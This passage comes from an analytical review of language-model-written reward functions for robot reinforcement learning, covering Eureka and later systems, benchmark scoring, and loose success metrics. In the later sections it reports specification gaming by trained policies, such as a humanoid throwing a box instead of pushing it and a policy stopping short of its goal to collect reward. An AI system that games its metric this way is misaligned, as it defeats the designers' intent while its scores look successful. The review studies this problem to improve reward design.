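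In another version, the bird observes the worm's position but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs eight steps to reach food. With no planning, it moves randomly whatever the reward. At intermediate depths, the best internal reward helps a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. At a depth of eight or more, the designer's reward produces the best behaviour, so no internal reward can improve on it.

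A bird that plans far enough ahead gains nothing from the novelty term, which is good evidence that the term is a means to getting worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a separate internal reward helps less as the agent becomes less limited. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible, is the example closest to robot control in their paper. The designer's reward subtracts 1 for each time step. The best internal reward was approximately the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it improved on the designer's reward at every setting except the coarsest. GPT-4 does much the same when it adds a reward term for how far a drawer is open.

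Potential-based shaping could not have helped the worm-hunting bird in this way. Singh and colleagues point out that its influence fades with learning, whereas the bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives. In a 2025 paper, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell treat learning itself as a decision process whose states include what the agent knows. Exploration bonuses are then a form of shaping within this larger process, and the paper gives broad conditions under which they can do only limited harm.

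### What this implies for the two readings

Eureka's inner loop is a limited learner in the sense of Sorg and colleagues. It has a fixed training budget, settings tuned for other rewards, and no guarantee of finding the best policy. The theory predicts that the best reward for such a learner will often look unlike F, and possibly unlike anything an engineer would write. The counter-intuitive rewards that Ma and colleagues report are a real finding about reward design, but they would be expected even if the goal had not changed.

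The designers did not specify that novelty matters to a forgetful bird. The search found this, as it did with thirst in the Hungry-Thirsty world. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises that the reward should communicate what the robot is to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues accept this as a warning to designers who guess at a reward, but the rewards found by their search contain a good deal of "how" and work better because of it. A reader of such a reward can easily mistake guidance on how to reach the goal for a new goal.

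A reward that led the bird to some other end and got it fewer worms would be a worse reward by definition. The definition also guarantees that the best candidate does no worse than F if the candidates include F itself as a reward. This guarantee applies to the best reward in the space, which 400 samples from GPT-4 may miss.

None of this depends on who or what proposes the candidates. Singh and colleagues simply tried combinations of values. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolved small programs that could read the agent's hunger, thirst and coordinates, and added their output to the usual reward in the Hungry-Thirsty world. It names three kinds of problem where such a search should help: varied environments, changing environments and short lives, in all of which the learner is short of time or stable experience. Faust, Francis and Mehta's *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement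 Learning* (2019) uses the same two levels, with an evolutionary search over rewards outside and ordinary reinforcement learning inside. GPT-4 makes much better first guesses and can read a task description, but it only proposes the rewards, which F still ranks.

### The argument from evolved drives

The best case for calling these rewards discovered objectives comes from animals. Singh and colleagues recount the observations that turned psychologists against the idea that all motivation derives from needs such as hunger. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to anything they need.

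Evolution presumably built in these drives because they helped animals reproduce. But the monkey at the window wants to look out, and it would be odd to say that it is really pursuing offspring. Animals also eat tasty food that meets no apparent bodily need, so the drive persists where it no longer serves its original function. The argument is that if selection for reproduction could produce creatures with ends of their own, then selection for worms produced a curious bird, and selection for F may produce robots with ends that are not part of F.

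Some experiments by Sorg and colleagues strengthen the analogy. In one, the worm-hunting bird can't tell two squares apart in a dark room. The best reward penalises places that the bird's model predicts badly, so the bird takes the long way round. The researchers then tested the same reward in a world where a giant fan, which the model also predicts badly, replaced the dark room. The bird ate 0.078 worms per step there, against 0.081 with the best reward for that world and 0.034 with the designer's own reward. Because a dislike of poorly understood places, selected in one world, worked almost as well in another, it seems more like a temperament than a solution to one task.

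Even if all of this is true of the bird, the search need not have found a new standard of success. Nobody chose reproduction as a goal for monkeys. In nature, and in simulations such as *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), births and deaths determine which drives persist, and there is no designer whose measure those drives could conflict with. The only wants involved are the monkey's. In a reward search, someone chose F, still cares about it, and discards a reward whose policies score badly. The dark-room penalty survived in the second world because the researchers counted worms again and the count was high.

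The analogy also supports the other side. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by maximising its expected number of descendants. Valuing eating and sex helps only agents without that understanding. Similarly, the bird's internal reward stopped helping once it could plan eight steps ahead.

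Eureka's robots also differ from animals in how long they learn from reward. An animal keeps learning from its reward system throughout its life, but Eureka uses the reward only during training. The finished policy maps observations to actions without receiving any reward. It may keep habits it learned from the reward, but it has no ongoing drive that could lead it to new behaviour.

That last point would fail if someone kept training with a generated reward in a new setting without F. The extra terms would then influence what the agent learns, with no metric to check their effect. Exploration bonuses illustrate the risk. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent with a bonus for novelty stays near a source of random change and neglects the task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the same kind of bonus leads the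 agent to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

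## Benchmark experiments: how far generated rewards raise the metric

The worm-hunting bird caught far more worms when it was rewarded for something other than the number of worms. In Eureka's main experiment, from 2023, Ma and colleagues applied the same idea to robots. They measured how well policies score on F when they learn from GPT-4's rewards, from human-written rewards or from F itself. Later systems mostly reuse the experiment's tasks and scoring method, so its details matter for interpreting their results too.

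### Eureka on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks come from IsaacGym and include legged robots, a quadcopter, a robot arm and single hands. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, in which two simulated five-fingered hands throw objects to each other, unscrew a bottle cap or stack blocks. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the human-written rewards.

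For every task, Ma and colleagues trained policies on four kinds of reward and scored them all on the benchmark's own F:

- the reward that Eureka found;
- the human-written reward, by the researchers who designed the task;
- F itself, which they label "Sparse";
- a reward from a version of Language to Rewards that they adapted to these tasks.

The best-known result is that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the more detailed results, Eureka was at or above the human level on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, and below it on the other five. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure appears to count ties as wins.

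Ma and colleagues also report an average normalised improvement of 52%. Since F measures speed in one task and successful rotations in another, they convert the results to a common scale, the human-normalised score:

(method's score − score after training on F) / |human score − score after training on F|

A reward that works no better than training on F scores 0, and one that works as well as the human-written reward scores 1. An improvement of 52% therefore means that Eureka's gain over training on F was, on average, about one and a half times the human-written reward's gain, not that the robots ran 52% faster.

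Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a newer model, GPT-4o, and compared it with their own search method, RF-Agent. Their paper, *RF-Agent*, gives raw scores for seven of the nine IsaacGym tasks.

| Task | What F measures | Trained on F | Human-written reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Distance gained per step | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | Distance gained per step | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
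| Quadcopter | Minus the distance to a target position | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot) | Minus the error in following a target velocity | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| AllegroHand | Consecutive successful rotations | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| ShadowHand | Consecutive successful rotations | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| FrankaCabinet (the drawer) | 1 if the drawer passes 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

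On AllegroHand, Eureka's normalised score is (22.55 − 0.03) / (11.41 − 0.03), or about 2. On the drawer task its score is almost 7, because the policy trained on the human-written reward opened the drawer in only 11% of attempts, barely more than the policy trained on F, and the formula divides by that small difference. A perfect drawer policy would score 13.7. One such task can dominate an average, so Ma and colleagues clipped every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

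The label "Sparse" is misleading for several tasks. In the first four rows, F is already a dense reward, because distance gained, distance to a target and velocity error all change from step to step. Training on F still works poorly. An ant trained on its own speed scored 0.14, against 6.75 with the human-written reward, while a humanoid trained on the same kind of F got about halfway to the human score. This is probably because F rewards forward movement but does not separately reward balance, which a robot needs before it can run. A reward can therefore improve on F even when F gives feedback at every step.

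Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on dexterous ones. It also trailed Eureka's first batch, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards. Ma and colleagues had given it an advantage by building its fixed set of reward terms from pieces of the human-written rewards where possible. Much of the difference seems to come from Eureka's ability to write arbitrary code, though Yu and colleagues had designed Language to Rewards for a motion planner rather than for reinforcement learning.

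### Which parts of the search raise the score

Ma and colleagues removed parts of Eureka to see which ones mattered. Cutting the training report down to the values of F caused an average loss of 28.6%, and tasks with many state variables lost more. So F can rank the candidates by itself, but GPT-4 writes better revisions when it also has figures for each reward term.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote 32 rewards, as many as two normal batches contain, without revising any of them. The best of these did worse than Eureka did after two batches on both benchmarks. This comparison is better evidence that revision helps than the paper's curves of the best reward so far, which would tend to rise even without revision. Eureka's first batches scored below the human-written rewards on average, and it overtook them only after several rounds.

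The older GPT-3.5 also lowered the scores but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most IsaacGym tasks.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first batch. On the Dexterity tasks they selected, this version beat both ordinary Eureka and the human reward, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, much of what Eureka adds is a better formula for combining quantities that people had already chosen.

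Eureka's most striking demonstration, in which a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through its fingers, has no human baseline. Ma and colleagues say nobody had achieved this before in simulation with such a hand. They first had Eureka find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while policies trained with only one of the two stages couldn't complete a single cycle. The result therefore depended on the two-stage schedule as well as the reward, and the people who wrote the sequence decided what counted as a spin.

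Text2Reward shows how well generated rewards perform without search. Xie and colleagues report that on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of the experts' rewards. On four tasks they did better on one of the two measures, such as final success rate in Pick Cube and Drawer Open, or learning speed in Open Cabinet Door. Each result averages five training runs. Xie and colleagues did not use a metric to select the best rewards, so this comparison avoids the selection problem described below. The result is also more modest, because most of the 13 results are ties.

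### Advantages on both sides

Both teams chose training settings that suited the human-written rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. This handicaps any generated reward that needs different settings, such as a smaller learning rate. Ma and colleagues think this may be why Eureka's training curves are less smooth than those of the human-written rewards. Eureka's lead might have been larger if the settings had been tuned for each reward.

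Other choices favour Eureka. The human side enters one reward per task, while Eureka enters the best result of five searches, which together try up to 400 candidates. Ma and colleagues mention this when they explain why their test of the training report uses the average over the five searches instead. Someone who runs only one search should expect a lower score than the published one. The people who wrote the human rewards presumably tried many versions too, but nobody recorded how many, so the comparison can't be redone with the same number of attempts on each side.

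Gao and colleagues reran Eureka with a smaller search of 80 candidates per task, the size of one of the five searches in the original experiment. With GPT-4o, Eureka beat the human-written reward on five of the seven tasks in the table and fell short on Ant and Humanoid. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it beat the human-written reward on only three. In the original experiment, Eureka matched or beat the human level on every IsaacGym task. The rerun changed both the model and the budget, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

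The scoring rule may also help Eureka a little. Ma and colleagues scored the policy at ten points in each final training run and kept the highest score. They did this for every method, but taking the maximum favors methods whose scores fluctuate more during training, as Eureka's do.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Each candidate gets only one training run, so the winner of a batch was probably lucky. If all 16 rewards in a batch were equally good and their scores followed the same bell curve, the highest score would be, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For the 80 candidates of a full search, the gap would be about 2.4 standard deviations.

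The effect can reverse a result. In Gao and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's final reward for the Ant scored 4.87 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34 between runs. If a batch contained 16 rewards of this quality, the best single run would score about 7.2, beating the human-written reward's 6.75 even though every reward in the batch was clearly worse on average.

The published Eureka scores avoid this error because they average five fresh training runs done at the end and exclude the lucky run that got the reward selected.

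If Eureka discards a good reward because of an unlucky training run, the fresh runs can't recover it. That lowers Eureka's final result, so it gives no reason to distrust a high one.

Some upward bias could remain, depending on how Ma and colleagues chose among the five searches. If they picked the search with the best score during the search, the fresh runs correct for that selection too. If they ran five fresh trainings for every search and then reported the highest average, a small bias remains. For five equally good rewards, the highest average would exceed the true value by about half the standard deviation of a single run. The human-written reward has only one average, so its score doesn't have this bias.

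*MLREF* removed parts of its system one at a time and found that the reduced versions often picked rewards that scored well in the search but poorly in the final evaluation. The paper attributes this to overfitting. Selection noise would produce the same pattern, and so would the change in training length, from 3,000 rounds in the search to 20,000 in the final evaluation.

### How strong is the human baseline?

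Ma and colleagues describe the human-written rewards as expert-level reward engineering, since active researchers in the field wrote them for tasks they had designed themselves. They also cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which most practitioners called their own rewards sub-optimal. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an expert who stops when the robot works well enough leaves plenty of room for improvement. A program that tries hundreds of versions has a good chance of finding a better reward.

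*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports, using results from the Eureka experiment, that policies trained on human-written rewards had an average success rate of 46% on the 20 Dexterity tasks. Policies trained on the success metric F averaged 5%, so the human-written rewards helped a great deal, but the policies trained on them still failed more often than they succeeded. On the drawer task, the human-written rewards hardly helped.

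The quality of the human-written reward seems to affect whether a generated reward beats it. Gao and colleagues split ten two-handed tasks into those where the human reward succeeds often and those where it doesn't. With GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates per task, Eureka reached less than half the human reward's success rate on three tasks in the first group (putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks). In the second group, all the automated methods did well. Sorting the tasks this way would produce part of the pattern by itself, because a human reward that scored well by chance is more likely to land in the first group, but a gap of more than half is hard to explain that way.

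The title of Booth and colleagues' paper names overfitting as one of the perils of trial-and-error design. A human-written reward that looks strong with these training settings might do worse with others. Eureka's rewards might too, because the search selected them with one algorithm and one set of settings.

"Better than human experts" therefore accurately describes many of these results if it means better than the reward that came with the benchmark. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 would beat the same experts if they had another week and 400 training runs.

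### Newer searches and the drawer problem

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 report higher scores than Eureka on the same kinds of task:

- RF-Agent arranges its past attempts in a tree and uses the whole tree, not just the last winner, to decide which reward to revise next.
- The uncertainty-aware process has the language model write the reward terms and leaves their weights to Bayesian optimisation, a numerical method that uses past scores to choose the next settings to try.
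- MLREF keeps a store of individual reward terms that have worked and combines them into new rewards.

All three papers reran Eureka with the same language model as the new system.

| New system | Tasks | Language model | Training runs per search | IsaacGym score, Eureka → new system | Two-handed success rate, Eureka → new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | 17 | GPT-4o; GPT-4o-mini for the two-handed tasks | 80, or 512 for the two-handed tasks | 2.00 → 2.68 | – |
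| Uncertainty-aware process | 35 | DeepSeek-V3 | About 40 (IsaacGym) and 58 (two-handed) to reach its best reward | 1.61 → 3.42 | 47% → 68% |
| MLREF | 17 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 80 | 2.14 → 3.29 | 66% → 71% |

The IsaacGym column gives average human-normalised scores. Figures from different rows aren't comparable because the papers include different sets of tasks. Yang and colleagues report a 132% gain over Eureka on IsaacGym, but the two averages they print give a gain of 113%.

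An average above 3 is impossible if no single score may exceed 3, so at least two of these papers dropped Ma and colleagues' limit. That gives the drawer a great deal of influence. MLREF opened it in 99.7% of attempts, which counts as 13.7 on the human-normalised scale and accounts for well over half of its total across seven tasks. MLREF's raw scores allow a recalculation:

| Average over seven IsaacGym tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
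|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| With scores limited to the range 0 to 3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Without the drawer | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

In both corrected rows, MLREF loses its reported 25.2% lead over the next-best system, and the 2023 method comes first. MLREF did solve the drawer task, which neither of the others did reliably. That is a real achievement, but on only one task. RF-Agent still leads in its own experiment after the same correction, though by less. Without the drawer task, it averages 1.34 and Eureka 1.19.

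Another problem with MLREF's human baseline is that the paper copies the human scores from Gao and colleagues but trains its own final policies for longer, at 20,000 rounds. Eureka scores 12.35 on the Ant in MLREF's experiment, compared with 5.77 in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A better language model may explain some of this difference, but even with GPT-4o, MLREF reached 10.77, well above anything Gao and colleagues got from the same model. Longer training probably explains much of the difference, and if so, it would have raised the human-written reward's score too. The comparison between the three automated systems is not affected, since they all got the same training.

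On the ten two-handed tasks, which are scored by success rate, MLREF has the best average but comes first on only two tasks, while Eureka comes first on five. Results also vary a lot between training runs on the same reward. Policies trained on Eureka's reward for lifting a pot succeeded 57% of the time with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which suggests that some runs learned the task almost perfectly and others not at all. With five runs per reward, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

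The choice of language model often makes more difference than the choice of search method. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised Eureka's average from 0.63 to 2.00. In MLREF, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o lowered success at opening a bottle from 99% to 4%. Newer models may write better rewards. They may also have been trained on more of them, as the benchmarks have been public for years and Ma and colleagues promised to release Eureka's generated rewards. The argument that GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the answers is much weaker for a model from 2026.

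Yang and colleagues' experiments give the best evidence of where the extra points come from. In their rerun of Eureka, scores got worse during the search on 23% of the IsaacGym tasks. In three-quarters of those cases, the language model had kept the same reward terms and changed only their weights, and on one task it kept switching between a few sets of weights without making progress. Using Bayesian optimisation to set the weights fixed most of this, and removing it lowered the scores. The optimiser works only with weights and scores, so whatever it adds to F comes from better tuning, not from a new idea about what the robot should do.

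### Large gains with the goal held fixed

The theory section mentioned a way to let a language model help without any risk of changing the goal, which is to have it write only the potential Φ and to leave the rest to fixed code. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, built nearly this. GPT-4o splits a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes a function Φ that measures how far the robot has got. The reward at each time step is then

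γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task's success condition holds

The bonus uses the benchmark's own success criterion, and the other two terms have a form that Ng and colleagues proved does not change the optimal policy. The system does not search over rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared the new method with the experts' rewards, with Text2Reward and with a method that uses a language model as a planner. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the new method almost always succeeded, while the others succeeded less than 15% of the time. The potential does not explain all of the improvement, because the policy also receives a description of the step it is on. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers kept that description and swapped in the expert's reward, so the reward also mattered.

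They also tried rewarding the robot with Φ directly, without subtracting its previous value. The success rate rose at first, then fell later in training while the total reward kept climbing, because the policy had found ways to collect a high progress score without finishing the task. The theorem rules out this failure when the previous value is subtracted, and the same progress function worked well in that form.

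The increase from under 15% to nearly 100% is as large as any in this literature, yet the goal provably stayed the same. Large improvements on F are therefore what we would expect when a weak learner gets a better training signal, and are not evidence that a system has found a new objective.

Benchmark scores could not reveal a new objective, because F is the only measure. An arm that ignored the drawer to pursue another goal would count as a failure, and one that pursued a second goal while opening the drawer would score the same as any other success. MLREF's score would be 99.7% whether the arm opened the drawer by pulling the handle or by wrenching at the edge.

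## Judging behaviour: policies that succeed without doing what was asked

A success metric is usually a line or two of code that someone wrote while building a benchmark. Ma and colleagues print all 29 of theirs in an appendix, each beside the task description that GPT-4 received, so readers can easily compare the description with what F measures. Some metrics, including the quadcopter's, match their descriptions closely, but others leave out most of what the description specifies.

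### What the formulas leave out

In the Kettle task, two simulated hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The success metric F is 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the water, tilt or hands. The metrics for several other two-handed tasks have similar gaps.

| Task | What the description asks for | When F is 1 | What could also score 1 |
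|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold the kettle and the bucket, one in each hand, and pour the water | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | A level kettle beside the bucket |
| BottleCap | Hold the bottle with one hand and open the cap with the other, without letting the cap fall | The distance is above 0.03 (presumably between cap and bottle) | A cap that drops to the floor |
| SwingCup | Hold the cup with two hands and swing it | The cup is within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of a target orientation | One hand tipping the cup part of the way |
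| GraspAndPlace | Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | The object is within 0.2 of the bucket | An object resting against the outside, if the bucket is small enough |

In PushBlock, the hands have to push two blocks to their goals. F gives half credit if only the left block arrives but none if only the right one does, although the description doesn't favour either side.

A loose metric doesn't prove that any policy exploited it. For Kettle, though, Ma and colleagues also print the reward code from the experiment where Eureka started from a human-written reward. The human reward function rewards keeping the fingers close to the two handles and, once both hands are near, keeping the spout close to the bucket. It has no term for pouring, and policies trained on it succeeded 11% of the time.

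GPT-4's revision kept the same three quantities but changed how much each one counts. At the finger distances in the training report, the reward for moving the spout towards the bucket grew by a factor of roughly 17 to 27 relative to the reward for moving the fingers towards the handles. Success rose to 91%. The new code still has no term for pouring, although it could have used the heights of the spout and the handle, both available to the function, as a rough measure of tilt. The adapted Language to Rewards system also wrote a Kettle reward that used only distances.

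So the 91% is how often the hands brought a spout to a bucket. The reward code contains none of GPT-4's knowledge of what people mean by "pour".

The mismatch between the metrics of DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward, mentioned in the opening section, is one of several inconsistencies in the benchmark's door tasks. The names of all four tasks contradict their descriptions. For example, the descriptions of the two DoorClose tasks ask the hands to open a closed door. F requires a handle distance above 0.5 for DoorOpenInward and below 0.5 for the other three.

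If a large distance between the handles means the doors are open, F contradicts the description in three of the four tasks. If it means they are closed, F contradicts only the description of DoorOpenOutward. A misprint in the appendix could explain the DoorOpenOutward case, but under the first reading GPT-4 still received the wrong verb in the other two or three tasks. A reward that followed the description would then have scored near zero, and the search would have discarded it.

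### Comments in place of the metric

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka once without F in the loop. The task was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, for which F measures only the distance gained. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. After each round, one of the researchers watched the robot and typed a comment in everyday language, which replaced the training report.

The first reward function gave credit for forward speed and penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling. The robot learned something like a forward squat jump. The researcher asked for running, and GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs, keeping a foot on the ground and holding the torso upright. The next policy resembled a duck walk, with alternating legs and a very low torso. GPT-4 then increased the reward for an upright torso and added a reward for height, and the robot hopped forward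 on one foot. In the fourth round, GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally.

Squat-jumping, duck-walking and hopping all cover ground, so F alone would rank them by speed. The preference for a running gait came only from the comments.

They worked despite mistakes in the code. The penalty for having both feet off the ground checks whether entries 54 and 55 of the observation are zero. According to the observation code printed in the same paper, those entries hold the forces on two joints, and the force-sensor readings begin at entry 75. A joint force is rarely exactly zero, so the penalty probably did almost nothing. The researcher based the next comment on the video, not on whether the code did what GPT-4 said it did.

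Ma and colleagues compared the result with ordinary Eureka by showing 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with comments and one of the best robot trained with F. The students varied in their familiarity with reinforcement learning and had no part in the project. A "large majority" preferred the robot trained with comments, though it ran "a bit slower". The researchers thought its gait was safer and more stable.

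With 20 raters, a majority needs at least 15 votes to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A large majority is probably at least that big, so people most likely did prefer that video. But all 20 raters compared the same two policies, so the study doesn't show that comments generally produce better gaits than F does. A second attempt with different comments might have produced the duck walk.

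The students were also giving their own preference, but the task as described was to run as fast as possible. Taken literally, that means the robot they liked less did better. People who write "as fast as possible" usually assume a normal way of running, but neither the instruction nor the formula includes that assumption.

### A model that watches the videos

This requires someone to watch the robot after every round, which is slow. In their 2026 study, Lee and colleagues instead used a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They call their system the Reward Design Agent. Their formal statement of the problem replaces F with a score S(π, I), which depends on both the policy π and the written instruction I, so the same policy can score differently under different instructions.

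GPT-5 does all the language and image work inside the loop. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms for those subtasks. After a training run on each candidate, GPT-5 receives images from three attempts along with the reward values at each step. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. The system averages these scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

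GPT-5 then reads a summary of what went wrong, rewrites at most one subtask and revises the reward. The system runs five rounds, with four candidates per round for robot arms and eight for humanoids.

F is no longer used to choose the winner, but it still affects the reward. The environment code in the prompt includes the success condition, the language model is told to write a reward that makes success likely, and that reward adds a large bonus when the condition holds.

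The experiments cover 12 table-top tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid pushes an object, moves a package, goes through a door and shoots a basketball. Lee and colleagues compared their system with the benchmarks' human-written rewards, with training on F, and with their own version of Eureka, which also used GPT-5 and got the same instructions and computing budget. They scored every policy on F and on an "alignment rate", for which a different model, GPT-4.1, rated videos from 1 to 5 on how well the robot had followed the instruction.

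On ManiSkill the two automated systems came out close. The Reward Design Agent averaged 0.95 on instruction-following and 0.90 on success, against 0.87 on both for Eureka. On HumanoidBench they separated:

| HumanoidBench task | Rating: human-written | Rating: Eureka | Rating: Reward Design Agent | Success: human-written | Success: Eureka | Success: Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
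| Push | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Package | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Eureka's policies succeeded more often, while the Reward Design Agent's policies followed the instructions better. Each system scored higher than the other on the kind of measure used to select its rewards.

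### The humanoid and its package

In the package task, the robot has to walk to a box, stand behind it, put both hands on it and push it smoothly to a target about two metres away. Eureka's humanoid threw the box instead. F was 1 in 95% of attempts, but the average rating for instruction-following was 0.29.

Throwing works because the success code checks only whether the horizontal distance between the box and the target is less than 0.1 metres. It ignores height, speed and the robot's hands, and the attempt ends as soon as the condition is true. A box that flies over the target at the right moment therefore counts as delivered while it is still in the air. The box is 0.8 metres wide but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, so a robot can throw it without much trouble.

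Eureka had the same instruction, including the part about both hands. GPT-5 could have rewarded hand contact, and perhaps some of its candidates did. But selecting on F did nothing to preserve such a term, and a clumsy push would have scored lower than a good throw.

The Reward Design Agent encountered a different shortcut, in which the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its upper body on it. GPT-5 reviewed the images, scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that contact was weak and uneven. It then rewrote the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push, and changed the reward to match. The old code scored each hand's contact from 0 to 1 and added a small reward based on the average. The new code multiplies the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two scores, so a robot that pushes with its torso or one hand gets almost no reward for the movement.

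The success rate reached 1.0 after the first or second round (the paper gives both). The rating for following the instruction was only about 0.30 at that stage and rose to 0.68 by the end, while Eureka's rating stayed at 0.28. That improvement came after F had reached its maximum, so F alone would have given no reason to continue the search.

This system scores its candidates against the subtasks, so when it rewrites one, it changes its own standard of success, as the first test in the opening section requires. The change is small, though, and the goal stayed the same. The instruction already specified both hands and firm contact, and GPT-5 made that more exact after a policy had got around it.

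Changing the standard also makes rewards from different rounds of the search harder to compare. The system returns the best reward from all five rounds, but it may have scored those rounds against different lists, so a 0.7 from the fourth round can represent better behaviour than a 0.7 from the first.

The printed example has another problem that GPT-5's review missed. Success earns a bonus of 8 and ends the attempt. A humanoid that stands upright behind the box, with the box just short of the target, collects roughly 0.5 per step from the other terms, which adds up to about 25 over the rest of a long attempt at the discount factor of 0.98 used here. The humanoid therefore earns more by stopping just short of the target than by finishing, much like the agent on a line that walked back and forth to collect its bonus.

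In the printed attempt, the box stops just outside the target, and the robot leans on it until time runs out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. That explanation fits, although the term names in the log differ from those in the printed code, so a different candidate may have produced the attempt. The seven subtask marks average 0.64 even though the box never reached the target. A search that ranks candidates by such marks can rank one that fails the task above one that succeeds with lower marks, which may partly explain the lower success rate on HumanoidBench.

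### What produced the improvement

Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a table-top task in which an arm plugs in a charger.

| Version | Instruction-following | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + each round continues from the best policy so far | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + review of the images | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

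Nearly all the gain in instruction-following came with the image review. But the review probably both guides GPT-5's revisions and supplies the score used to pick the winner. If so, adding it to Eureka changed both steps, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better revisions and how much from no longer selecting on F. A version that used the review for revisions but still selected on F would have separated the two effects.

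The last row is less reliable. The per-task charts show the full system with a success rate of 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package, an average of about 0.84. That is almost the same as the version without subtasks, so if the charts are right, subtasks added very little.

Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised the full system's instruction-following score from 0.46 to 0.84 and its success score from 0.20 to 1.00. But a single humanoid task takes 240 to 360 GPU hours, which is presumably why each task has only three independent runs. A success rate of 0.67 may therefore mean only that two of the three runs worked.

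### How far to trust the ratings

No people rated the videos in this study. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to select the rewards and a different model, GPT-4.1, to judge the results, in order to reduce bias. But both models come from OpenAI and may well overlook the same flaws. A search that keeps behaviour GPT-5 rates highly will tend to find behaviour that GPT-4.1 also rates highly, whether or not a person would agree.

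The basketball result suggests that this matters. The Reward Design Agent's policies scored a perfect 1.00 for following the instruction and 0.00 for success. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. The top mark on the rating scale is only for videos in which the robot performs all actions and achieves all goals, yet GPT-4.1 apparently gave it to a robot that never scored a basket. Without this task, the Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka on HumanoidBench shrinks by about two-fifths, with averages of 0.60 and 0.46.

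Other figures are inconsistent. For human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the average scores for instruction-following and success are 0.25 and 0.08 in the text but 0.16 and 0.05 in the chart. The chart's averages match the per-task results. According to the paper, each task has 60 ratings, which are divided by 5 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. That would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but the charts contain zeros. Every per-task rating is also a multiple of 1/24 after rounding, a pattern expected from six ratings rather than 60.

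None of this undermines the package result, because throwing a box is clearly different from pushing it, and readers can check that the success code permits both. The size of the average advantage is much less certain. Lee and colleagues also wrote the HumanoidBench instructions themselves, because the benchmark has no written descriptions. They based the instructions on the official task definitions, but their requirement to use both hands is not in the success code.

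### Checking the reward before training

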